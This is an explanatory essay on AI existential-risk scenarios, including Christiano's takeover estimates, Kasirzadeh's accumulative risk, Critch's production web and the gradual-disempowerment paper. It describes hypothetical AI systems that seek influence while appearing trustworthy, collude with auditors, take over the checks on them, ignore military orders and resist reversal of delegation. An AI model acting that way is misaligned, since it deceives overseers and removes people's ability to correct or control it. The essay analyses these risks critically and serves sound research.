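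Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh consequences as carefully as Greenblatt supposes. He says that when current models defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious persona. An AI in that state might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests, in which case its dependence on human workers would not protect anyone.

### Dying and having a bad future

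Christiano published a set of estimates in 2023 that separate the chance of dying from the chance of a bad future. They include what happens if AI never takes over:

| Outcome | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% |
| Total chance of an irreversibly bad future | 46% |

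Christiano's 22 per cent chance of AI takeover consists of a 15 per cent chance that AI built by people takes over and a 7 per cent chance that a later generation, built by AI, does. He thought most people would die in half of all takeovers, which contributes 11 percentage points to the chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. Other causes add 9 points, bringing that chance to 20 per cent. He put the total chance that the future goes irreversibly wrong at 46 per cent, and most people live in more than half of those cases (26 points).

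Christiano once labels the 9 per cent "extinction", but he defines it as the death of most humans, so the chance that nobody survives must be lower, perhaps much lower. Multiplying his 22 per cent chance of takeover by Greenblatt's 25 per cent chance of extinction after a takeover gives 5.5 per cent. That figure mixes two people's guesses, but it shows that a p(doom) of 46 per cent can go with a much smaller chance that everyone dies.

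Christiano warned readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said they changed from day to day. Only the 15 per cent for a takeover by AI that people build had much to do with his work. The other 15 per cent covers futures ruined in ways that don't require an AI to seize power, namely a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments and people driving themselves crazy during very fast change.

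## Slow failure in the work of Christiano and Kasirzadeh

Four years before he published those estimates, Christiano described in *What failure looks like* (March 2019) how AI could ruin the future without one powerful system taking everyone by surprise. The essay tells two connected stories. In the first, society gets better at hitting targets it can measure while losing the ability to pursue what it wanted. In the second, AI systems that seek influence spread through business and government until a crisis exposes them.

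Christiano assumed that people would use AI throughout the economy before it could overpower them. If progress were fast enough, he expected something closer to the usual picture of a sudden takeover, with the same problems arising inside one AI laboratory. In both stories, he also assumed that developers had failed at *intent alignment*, which means building AI that tries to do what its users want.

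### Optimising what people can measure

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help was good. Machine learning is very good at trial and error, so Christiano expected it to make persuasion more powerful without improving Bob's judgement as much.

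He thought the same gap would widen across society:

| Who | What they can measure | What people want | Where it leads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | Profit | Useful products | Manipulating customers, capturing regulators, theft |
| Investors | Wealth on paper | Real influence over how the money is used | Advisers who convince them they have had an effect |
| Police | Complaints and reported crime | Safety | Suppressed complaints and hidden failures |
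| Legislators | Appearing to solve problems | Solving them | Convincing stories that hide the problems |

For a while, people would notice these failures and choose better measures. As the world became more complicated, this work would become too hard for unaided human reasoning, and people would hand it to systems that also pursue something measurable. Millions of systems working towards simple goals would then oppose attempts at large reforms.

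There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would get richer for a time, and the process would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Well-informed people could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' aims were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Human values would end up as one of many influences on the future, and not an especially strong one.

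This story's weak point is its assumption that people can't keep improving their measures, which they have often done before. Criminologists, for example, ask random samples of people whether they have been victims of crime, which picks up offences that nobody reported to the police. AI could make checks like this cheaper and better.

Christiano took up this possibility in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), in which society handles AI more competently than he expected. AI runs factories, manages investments and designs weapons that people no longer understand, so they judge it by results. Early on, an AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People fix these early problems by penalising any fraud that comes to light later and by adding more checks.

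But AI systems gradually take over the checks as well. Eventually, the only way to find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons is to ask another AI. People train AI watchdogs but can't tell their real warnings from false ones. When the checks finally fail, no report shows it, and people end up "either dead or totally disempowered".

The story was not Christiano's prediction. He thought alignment would probably be easier and the outcome better. He set the story over about three years, and said a much slower version would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. The story makes a good case that adding more checks is not enough if AI runs all of them, but it gives much less reason to think people would let every independent check disappear.

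### Influence-seeking systems

Developers train AI by trying enormous numbers of variations and keeping those that perform well. If one of the resulting systems wants influence for some purpose of its own, it has a good reason to perform well, because people give more responsibility to systems that do. Its test scores would look the same as those of a system that only wanted to do its job.

Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One reason to worry is that influence is useful for a very wide range of goals, while the goal developers intend is a narrow target. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so the system might settle on roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough to scheme. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would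 appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

If influence-seeking behavior did appear in AI systems, removing it could be very difficult. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy would also reward systems that are good at seeming trustworthy. Overseers would have to understand more than the systems they were checking, and automated overseers might also seek influence.

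The story then unfolds in stages:

1. Influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and look harmless.
2. A few fail badly. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, for example.
3. People fix these small failures, perhaps so well that they never get a medium-sized warning.
4. Society comes to depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together.
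5. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack causes some systems to fail. This makes the crisis worse, and more systems fail.
6. Afterwards, people are left with powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably can't get rid of.

Until the fourth stage, a system that misbehaved would lose influence, because people could replace it. After that, it might gain more by misbehaving. The danger also depends on many systems failing together. Suppose ten essential services each fail in one year out of a hundred. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is effectively zero if the failures are unrelated, but 1 in 100 if they all come from one shared flaw.

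Christiano also described a version with no disaster, in which military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. They would panic and try to respond, but their response would depend on the same systems.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people might never regain control. By the time they had delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they would have no other way of getting it done, and the AI employees could stop them from reversing the change. This is one of the few concrete arguments that the loss of control would be permanent, but it depends on the AI employees opposing a reversal. If the AI employees wanted people to be able to reverse the change, doing so would be expensive but possible.

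### A misreading of the essay

In a 2021 comment on Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that the original wording of Christiano's essay had led journalists to conclude that the risk of a sudden or violent takeover was relatively low.

Christiano used the phrase "going out with a whimper" only for his story about measurement. He called the end of the influence-seeking story "going out with a bang" and expected it to involve "lots of obvious destruction". He has since agreed that this was an understatement. His 2023 estimates of deaths from AI takeover don't fit the mild reading either. That reading is understandable, because the "whimper" phrase is memorable and Christiano opened by rejecting the stereotype of a malicious AI that quickly defeats humanity.

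*What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion* (2020), a summary of the essay and the debate about it, compares the influence-seeking story to Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. AI's abilities would grow gradually, but the turn would be fairly sudden. The summary leaves open whether AI-controlled forces would carry out mass killing in either story.

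### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* has a different kind of slow failure in mind, one in which no AI has to seek influence or end up in charge. The paper compares two hypotheses:

- **Decisive:** an abrupt, large-scale event, caused by superintelligence, leads to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The standard example is Bostrom's imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and destroys humanity in the process.
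- **Accumulative:** many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience, until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Kasirzadeh compares accumulative existential risk to climate change, in which many minor emissions together do serious harm. The smaller disruptions are harms that people usually discuss under AI ethics, such as manipulation, surveillance and job losses. Many researchers treat these separately from existential risk. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told CNN that the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were not "existentially serious" in the way his own were. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, this separation is a mistake, because enough of the smaller harms could add up to an existential one.

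The paper's main example is a thought experiment set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER" after its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Cyberattacks have grown from identity theft into a threat to national infrastructure. Constant surveillance has led people to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

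The collapse then goes as follows:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. Blackouts interrupt essential services, and financial markets that were already unstable crash.
3. Protests and riots spread. People have learned to distrust what they see and hear, which makes it harder to restore order.
4. Small errors in AI systems grow into failures in healthcare and communications.
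5. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts turn into larger wars.
6. Civilisation faces a collapse that may be irreversible.

The early steps are easy to believe, but the example doesn't show how much the build-up matters. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could bring down a society that has become fragile enough, but an attack that blacked out much of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A better example would start with a shock that the world of 2025 could have absorbed. The last step also needs more support, because Kasirzadeh doesn't explain what would prevent survivors from rebuilding over several centuries, even if wars and blackouts made recovery very slow.

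### What systems analysis adds

Systems analysis is the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. Kasirzadeh uses it to trace how a disturbance starts in one part, spreads to connected parts, grows through feedback and perhaps pushes the whole system past a threshold. For example, a small trading error can set off a chain of automated trades, and the failure of one power station can overload others. Kasirzadeh applies this analysis to the economy, politics and the military. In one feedback loop, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken.

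This way of thinking helps explain how disasters can happen without any single part failing badly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex, tightly connected systems are prone to catastrophes in which minor failures interact in unforeseen ways, even if each component seems to work as intended. If that is true of AI, testing each model separately will miss part of the risk.

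Systems analysis also separates the trigger from the weakness that makes it dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shock too big for society to absorb. The chance of at least one such shock over 50 years is about 5 per cent. If AI-related harms weaken society until it can't absorb shocks that have a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, the 50-year chance rises to about 39 per cent, even though shocks are no more common than before. An investigator who looked only at the final shock would blame a cyberattack or a market crash and overlook how AI-related harms had weakened society.

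For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, including international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

Those bodies would need to know what to look for, but the hypothesis is hard to test. Kasirzadeh leaves the choice of damage thresholds to later work and acknowledges that researchers still have to model the feedback loops and check those models against historical data. Until they do, almost any outcome is consistent with the hypothesis. If society recovers from a shock, a supporter can say that it had not yet reached the threshold.

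One possible test of the accumulative hypothesis is to measure how quickly societies recover from AI-related shocks. Ecologists and climate scientists have found that some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. If power grids, markets or public trust took longer to recover after each shock, that would be evidence for the hypothesis. Steady or faster recovery would count against it.

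The historical evidence is mixed. Past civilisations have collapsed without causing human extinction. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now spread around the world, but most economies recovered within a few years, which would be surprising if the system were close to permanent collapse. Interconnected countries can also help each other recover by sending vaccines, loans and spare parts.

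Kasirzadeh concludes that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may be so, but both rest mainly on thought experiments, so even if they are equally plausible, both could be unlikely.

### Slow causes and severe outcomes

A slow cause can still lead to extinction. The MISTER example stops at collapse, but the survivors could later die out. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described a slow route to extinction in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

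In Critch's story, companies adopt software that advises managers and then replaces them. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated ones increasingly trade with one another, forming what Critch calls a "production web" that needs nothing from human-run businesses. Workers leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become so cheap that it is hard to prove in court that the companies are doing any harm. By the time people agree that the companies threaten human survival, people rely on them for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies gradually use up or ruin things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until nobody can survive.

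Critch tells the story three times, changing which jobs are automated first and whether banks keep up, and each version ends in human extinction. Competition drives the process, so shutting down one company, or giving it better goals, would leave room for another. This is a strong argument against relying on safeguards that cover one company at a time. The extinction ending is less convincing, because people would have years to watch their farmland and water disappear, and even a slight preference among the AI systems for keeping people alive might be enough to save them, as Greenblatt argues about AI takeover.

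The stories combine speed and severity in several ways:

| Story | Build-up | Final stage | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimising what people can measure | Slow | No clear turning point | People live on with little influence |
| Influence-seeking systems | Slow | Usually sudden | Loss of control, with an uncertain death toll |
| Perfect storm MISTER | Slow | Sudden | Collapse that may be irreversible |
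| Production web | Slow | Slow | Extinction |
| Paperclip AI | Fast | Fast | Extinction |

Fast causes don't always have the worst outcomes either, because people might survive even a very quick AI takeover. A government that ranked AI risks by speed alone could treat a takeover that nearly everyone survived as more serious than the slow extinction Critch describes.

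## The 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development* that people could lose control of the future as AI gradually improves and becomes a more competitive choice than a person for almost every role in society, including making decisions, creating art and keeping people company. This could happen without AI systems ending up with the wrong aims, as they do in Christiano's stories, or society breaking down in a crisis, as it does in Kasirzadeh's.

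The six authors posted the paper in January 2025. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. By October 2026, CBS News had covered the idea in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

### Why institutions serve people

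The paper starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they can't run without human work and thought. People have some explicit control over these systems, for example when they vote or choose what to buy. But that dependence also forces the systems to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate, whether or not anyone votes for it. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

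Explicit control often depends on implicit control. An election result binds a government partly because soldiers, officials and taxpayers might stop cooperating if the government ignored it. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that someone who goes on the radio today and claims to be the new president still has to win over a lot of soldiers, whereas a person with administrator access to an army of robots wouldn't have to convince anybody.

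The argument has six steps, and some have much better support than others:

| Step | Best support |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The economy, culture and the state broadly serve people, though nothing guarantees it | Evidence, such as longer lives and higher incomes |
| 2. They do so partly because they depend on human work and thought | Historical analogy |
| 3. As they come to depend less on people, people become less able to steer them | Historical analogy, mainly with oil states |
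| 4. AI will pursue the harmful incentives that already exist more effectively | Evidence that the incentives exist, conjecture about AI's effect |
| 5. Trouble in one system makes the others worse | Evidence that the systems affect one another, conjecture about how strongly |
| 6. People end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently | Conjecture |

History only partly supports the second step. Being needed gives people bargaining power only if they can withhold their labor. Plantation owners in the Americas depended on enslaved people, who had almost no say in anything. People whom nobody needs can also do well if others who are needed care about them. Retired people do little paid work, yet most rich democracies give them pensions and healthcare, because they vote and because younger people have parents and expect to grow old themselves. AI would be new in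 that it could take away nearly everyone's bargaining power at once.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that these systems have often harmed people, including through seized property, revoked rights and genocide. But they argue that even the worst regimes relied on people, which left people with some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. That collapse can take a long time. North Korea's government survived a 1990s famine that killed hundreds of thousands of its people, and Duvenaud himself cites North Korea as evidence that people's control over states is already weak.

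### The economy

Companies need workers to make things and customers who can afford to buy them, and most people get their money from wages. Work also gives people security. Duvenaud points out that someone who loses all their savings today can start again by selling their labour. Without that option, people's only asset would be their capital, and it is hard to see how anyone who lost it would recover.

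AI would replace people's labour first and then more and more of their judgement. Employers would have less reason to pay or train people, and investors less reason to put money into universities. A company that kept its human staff out of loyalty would have higher costs than its rivals. Even where cost didn't matter, using people could look irresponsible. Duvenaud says that once machines are better surgeons, putting a human in charge of an operation will seem like having a child do it on Take Your Kid to Work Day. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes similar pressure on company boards, which might see the share price plummet after overruling an AI's far better strategy.

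Economists usually reply that there is no fixed amount of work to go round. By the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Duvenaud agrees, but doubts that this will keep people in jobs. If a machine does the work of two people for a dollar an hour, no employer will pay a person more than 50 cents an hour for the same work. If it also costs 60 cents an hour to supervise that person and correct their mistakes, an employer would lose money by hiring them, even for free.

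This is ordinary economics, but whether it will apply to most jobs depends on how cheap and capable AI becomes. Low wages would matter less if machines made most goods very cheap. They would matter most for buying things that machines also need, such as land and energy.

People own the AI, so they might live on the profits from their investments instead, but Duvenaud thinks this protection is more fragile than it looks. English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had the political connections and could see the new industries growing, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Something similar may already be happening with AI. When Duvenaud recorded the interview in August 2025, ordinary investors had no direct way to buy shares in AI companies such as Anthropic and xAI.

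But the aristocrats lost ground to other people, and some of their descendants are still rich. The comparison is a reason to expect that owners who take no part in a new economy will receive a shrinking share of it, but not that they will lose everything. Duvenaud admits he has no conclusive argument that people couldn't go on collecting a small rent forever, and calls this one of the "fuzzier parts of this whole story".

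Even a small rent could make people rich. Duvenaud imagines a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times as large as today's. If it were a thousand times as large and people received 1 per cent of its output, they would have ten times what the whole world economy produces now. They would still have very little economic influence, because the other 99 per cent would go to purposes other than theirs.

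### Culture

In the argument about culture, which Duvenaud credits mainly to Kulveit, ideas and customs evolve by spreading, changing and dying out. Until now they have needed human hosts, so a custom that killed or impoverished its followers tended to disappear. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* explains that this has confined culture to forms that keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. That limit would no longer apply if nobody's productivity mattered.

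Duvenaud's most extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says rejected violence and sex. The example is imperfect because only the sect's spiritual elite gave up sex, and the Catholic Church spent decades destroying the movement through crusade and inquisition. The general claim is plausible, but historians can't easily tell whether a culture died out because it was bad for its members or because its neighbours had a bigger army.

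AI would replace people as makers of culture, and for some people as friends and advisers. AI systems could also pass ideas to one another, and norms harmful to people might develop among them. People who spend much of their day talking to AI would pick up their ideas from it. Duvenaud thinks activists who once fought over Wikipedia articles will now fight over how ChatGPT presents a controversial subject.

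The incentive to make things that are good for an audience is not very strong now, and it would weaken further. People often regret the time they spend watching short clickbait videos. The people who make these videos know this, but they would get fewer views if they made long educational ones instead. Duvenaud argues that giving every video-maker a loyal AI would not solve this, because the market would still reward clickbait.

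*Memetic Capture* (2026), a follow-up paper, describes culture as the entry point of the whole process, because it gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. The paper also presents the danger as more than speculative, on the grounds that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. The evidence for these effects is mixed. In 2023 Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* on an experiment during the 2020 American election, in which they gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of one chosen by an algorithm. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes barely changed over three months. Three months is too short to rule out a slow change in what people value, but the experiment is a reason to doubt that algorithms easily change people's politics.

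Human work could also drift away from human values before AI replaces the workers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people working with AI might outcompete people working without it, even if their AI-assisted work no longer reflected their values.

### The state

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and usually need people's consent, even if only grudging. Duvenaud believes Western states have treated people well for the past two or three centuries "because they've needed us". Countries that allowed their people freedom and private property grew faster and so became more powerful.

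British history partly fits this account. In 1918, at the end of a war that had required enormous numbers of soldiers and workers, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30. But New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893 without any such war, and women in both countries had campaigned for decades. Economic and military need explains only part of why states shared power.

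AI could replace the workers whose wages governments tax, as well as soldiers, police and civil servants. Governments would then have less reason to educate people or to let them move and organise freely. Duvenaud expects some governments to see their citizens as a danger. If 30 or 40 per cent of people had no work and lived on a basic income from the state, campaigning for a bigger payment might be their only way to get richer, and they would have plenty of time to do it. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people competing for shares of a fixed budget would be like baby birds cheeping for food. A government that tolerated constant protest might fall behind one that suppressed it.

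Duvenaud concedes that people could also campaign together for a larger budget. Mass unemployment has not always had this effect. Protesters filled Spain's main squares in 2011, and unemployment passed 26 per cent in 2013, but the state survived and kept holding elections. Spain expected its unemployed to work again, though, and a country with permanent mass unemployment might behave differently.

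Duvenaud also expects politicians to rely on AI advisers until they do little more than pass on the advice. At first, this could make them better at representing voters. Voters would elect candidates who promised to keep people in charge and protect jobs, but those politicians would have no workable way to slow automation without weakening the country against its rivals. Officials might also no longer understand the AI systems running public services well enough to change them.

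Duvenaud expects people to lose part of their influence through gradual disempowerment and then lose the rest much faster, through a coup or an AI takeover that their weakened position makes easier.

### A state that lives on AI profits

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits and so has little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. Extending the example over a few decades shows how the three systems might fail together.

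In a hypothetical country, the government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from people's wages and spending. A long general strike would force it to negotiate. After companies automate most jobs, revenue rises to $300 billion, but only $15 billion comes from ordinary people and the rest from AI companies. If every citizen then refused to work or pay taxes, the government would lose 5 per cent of its income. A company that paid a third of the total could do far more damage by moving abroad.

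For now, the government can afford generous benefits and pays them, so most people are better off. But when AI companies ask for looser limits on automation, ministers have a strong reason to agree. The same companies make the AI assistants that people rely on for news, and these assistants describe jobs reserved for humans as wasteful and unsafe, which may be true by this time. A party that wants to bring back human officials faces sceptical voters, hostile businesses and a neighbouring country that doesn't require them and is growing faster.

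Years later, a new government cuts the benefits. People can vote against it if elections still determine who governs. But they can't strike because they have no jobs, and they buy too small a share of what the economy produces for a boycott to have much effect.

Oil states are the closest real parallel. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares countries that would live on AI revenue to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which political scientists call *rentier states* because they live mainly on income from a resource and depend less on their citizens' work. Many citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live comfortably, with government jobs and subsidised services, but have little say in how their monarchs rule. This suggests that a state that needs its people's work less may still look after them while giving them very little power.

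Political scientists disagree about whether oil causes this. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found that relying more on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in the North Sea in 1969, and it remains one.

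Norway's experience supports the token-tax paper's advice to pass AI taxes early, before governments lose their incentive to look after people. But Norway still depends on its citizens' work, unlike a country that had automated nearly everything, so the evidence from oil states covers only the early stages of automation.

### Why one system might not rescue another

In the imaginary country, people try to repair one system using another that is already in trouble. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to be a general problem. People might use the state and public opinion to protect their economic position. But companies that profit from replacing people will use some of their growing wealth to influence both, and will become even richer if they succeed. AI could also give states far more influence over what people think and do, which would make it harder for people to organise.

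*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that governments tend to act on visible emergencies. They might rescue an industry about to collapse while ignoring the slow decline in people's economic role, because that decline would never become a crisis on any particular day. The institutions that should correct this mistake would be just as short-sighted.

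Money, politics and the media clearly affect one another, but the paper's conclusion depends on how strongly. If people lose 10 per cent of their original influence and each loss causes another half as large, the losses level off at a total of 20 per cent. If each loss instead causes another of the same size, people have no influence left after ten rounds. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to fear something like the second case, but no measurements that would distinguish it from the first.

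One part of society has sometimes corrected another. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil, one of the world's most powerful companies, after years of hostile reporting had helped turn the public against it. Such corrections make a runaway process less likely than the paper suggests, at least while people still run the courts and newspapers. They are less reassuring if AI comes to do most of the reporting and legal work.

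### Permanence and survival

Kulveit and colleagues would call the result an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because humanity would have permanently lost its potential. The conference version describes the loss of influence as "effectively irreversible". People would need votes, strikes, money or public persuasion to reverse it, but they would have lost these powers. The new system also wouldn't collapse when it failed to meet people's needs, as some past regimes did, because it would no longer depend on people. Since the process would be worldwide, there would be no unaffected country to help.

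These are good reasons to think recovery would be very hard, but they don't show that it would be impossible, which is Sienicki and Sienicki's stricter test. Whether people could recover depends a lot on whether AI systems that still followed instructions would help them take back control, the main question in "Would AI that obeys people prevent gradual disempowerment?"

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's accounts for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. This is a fair criticism. The 2025 paper's argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, but it does depend on AI becoming more competitive than people at nearly everything. If progress stalled with people doing a fifth of all essential work, they could still go on strike.

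Kulveit and colleagues are more tentative about extinction. They write that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", because people need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish and might become unable even to feed themselves.

In Duvenaud's account of how this could happen, life is very good at first, perhaps for a long time. Goods and services are cheap, people live in luxury, and nobody has much reason to take anything else from them. The danger comes once the machine economy has doubled so many times that something basic, such as land or energy, becomes scarce again. Other members of society might then see a small group of people living on an acre of land as "criminally decadent", because the same resources could support millions of digital minds. Property taxes could force the group out without anyone attacking it, just as such taxes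 already push some older people out of houses bigger than they need.

The length of the comfortable period would depend on how fast the economy grew. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and about 90,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth's surface, so energy use could double roughly 12 times before it equalled all of that sunlight. That would take more than 400 years if energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, but about 12 years if it doubled every year, roughly the pace of the robot economy in *AI 2027*. Competition for farmland would begin well before then.

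The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected, much as Greenblatt does, that letting people keep part of the Earth would require almost no sacrifice. Duvenaud replied that perhaps no one could promise this on everybody's behalf. A city with one government can decide to protect a neighboring forest and its monkeys. But if the city grows piecemeal, whoever lives beside the last patch of forest has a lot to gain by taking it.

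This is a strong reply because it explains how people could lose their land even if sparing them would cost the economy as a whole almost nothing. But it only works if no authority can protect them, and many governments protect nature reserves from their neighbours, though imperfectly. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that this part of the story is "very fuzzy and far into the future", and that any particular version of it sounds a bit far-fetched.

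### What the authors propose

Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest partial measures, which 80,000 Hours sorts into four groups:

| Aim | Proposals | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure and monitor | Track how much influence people and AI have in each system, and identify warning signs | Influence is hard to define |
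| Limit AI's influence | Require human oversight, tax AI revenue progressively, and encourage cultural norms that support human agency | Countries and companies that accept limits may fall behind |
| Strengthen human control | Improve democratic processes, keep AI understandable, and develop competitive AI delegates that represent people | The delegates might end up making the decisions |
| Align whole systems | Study how to keep large systems of people and AIs in line with human values | The research is at an early stage |

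The tax proposal is awkward because *Gradual Disempowerment* also uses a state that depends on AI taxes as an example of how governments stop needing people. Who controls the money matters. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. If people had no other income, they would depend on officials who could halve their dividend. Shares that people owned would be harder to take away, but the owners would still depend on courts to protect their ownership.

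If only one country required human oversight, it might grow more slowly than its rivals, so such rules would work best as part of an international agreement. Duvenaud thinks good outcomes probably require strong global coordination, but worries that a badly designed arrangement could trap everyone in it. AI may make agreements between countries easier to reach and enforce, while people's influence over those countries declines. Duvenaud doesn't know which will happen first. If effective agreements come too late, people may have little say in their terms.

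Better measurement is the easiest of the four to start on. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Deger Turan, a co-author of the paper and head of the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Building such an index requires defining what a group of people wants and estimating what would have happened if the group had wanted something else.

Duvenaud was also helping to train language models only on text from before a cut-off date, such as 1930. Researchers could ask such a model to predict the newspaper headlines of 1940, compare its predictions with the real ones and improve their methods. They could then use the same methods with a current model to forecast the headlines of 2035. That would at least give them a track record to check, which forecasts of slow social change usually lack.

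## Would AI that obeys people prevent gradual disempowerment?

Much AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence even if that research succeeded. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Mowshowitz treats this as the default outcome if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, and he doubts that people would survive it for long. Critics object that AI that follows instructions should leave people in charge, and that real-world change is slower and involves more conflict than the theory assumes.

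### Loyal advisers and competition

If everyone had an honest AI adviser that was better than any human expert, the advisers could warn people before they lost control of the economy and suggest ways to keep it. 80,000 Hours lists this among the reasons someone might expect the problem of gradual disempowerment to be solved by default, once people have avoided the other dangers of AI.

The trouble is that good advice to each person can add up to a bad result for everyone. Imagine two rival airlines whose owners would both like to keep human managers. Their yearly profits, in millions of dollars, depend on what both of them do:

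| | Rival keeps human managers | Rival hands over to AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Keep human managers** | 10 | 2 |
| **Hand over to AI** | 15 | 8 |

An honest adviser would tell each owner to hand management over to AI, because that pays better whatever the rival does. Both airlines then earn 8 instead of 10, and neither has human managers. Both owners foresaw this and got sound advice, but neither could prevent it alone. The warning signs may also arrive late. 80,000 Hours points out that the first companies and politicians to rely on AI would do well, which would encourage their competitors to copy them.

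The owners could escape by making a binding agreement. Within a country, a government can set a rule for everyone, as most have done with child labour. Agreements between countries are harder, but every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Affordable substitutes for those chemicals soon became available, though, whereas an agreement to keep people in important jobs might mean giving up a great deal of growth.

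Current AI agents are not very good at this kind of cooperation. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated groups of users who shared resources, and compared a single agent serving everyone with a team of agents, one for each user. The teams produced worse results for the group in every setting, and failed completely in two of them when the agents couldn't communicate. Communication helped, but a substantial gap remained. In a test of personal assistants, the single agent fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Agents in teams stalled, overrode one another and made things up.

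Better agents may well learn to cooperate, so these results are weak evidence about the long run. And if a whole society used the arrangement that worked best, a single agent, whoever controlled that agent would have enormous power.

Helping one person can also harm someone who has no agent involved. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested assistants in simple simulated grid worlds, each containing an assistant, its user and a bystander. The bystander lost power in 27 to 96 per cent of the worlds, depending on the conditions, although nobody had told the assistant to harm anyone. More capable assistants did not always do more damage, and how often the bystander lost power varied greatly with the assistant's objective. Developers might therefore be able to train assistants that do less harm to bystanders, but a company might not choose an assistant that looked after its rivals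 or its former employees.

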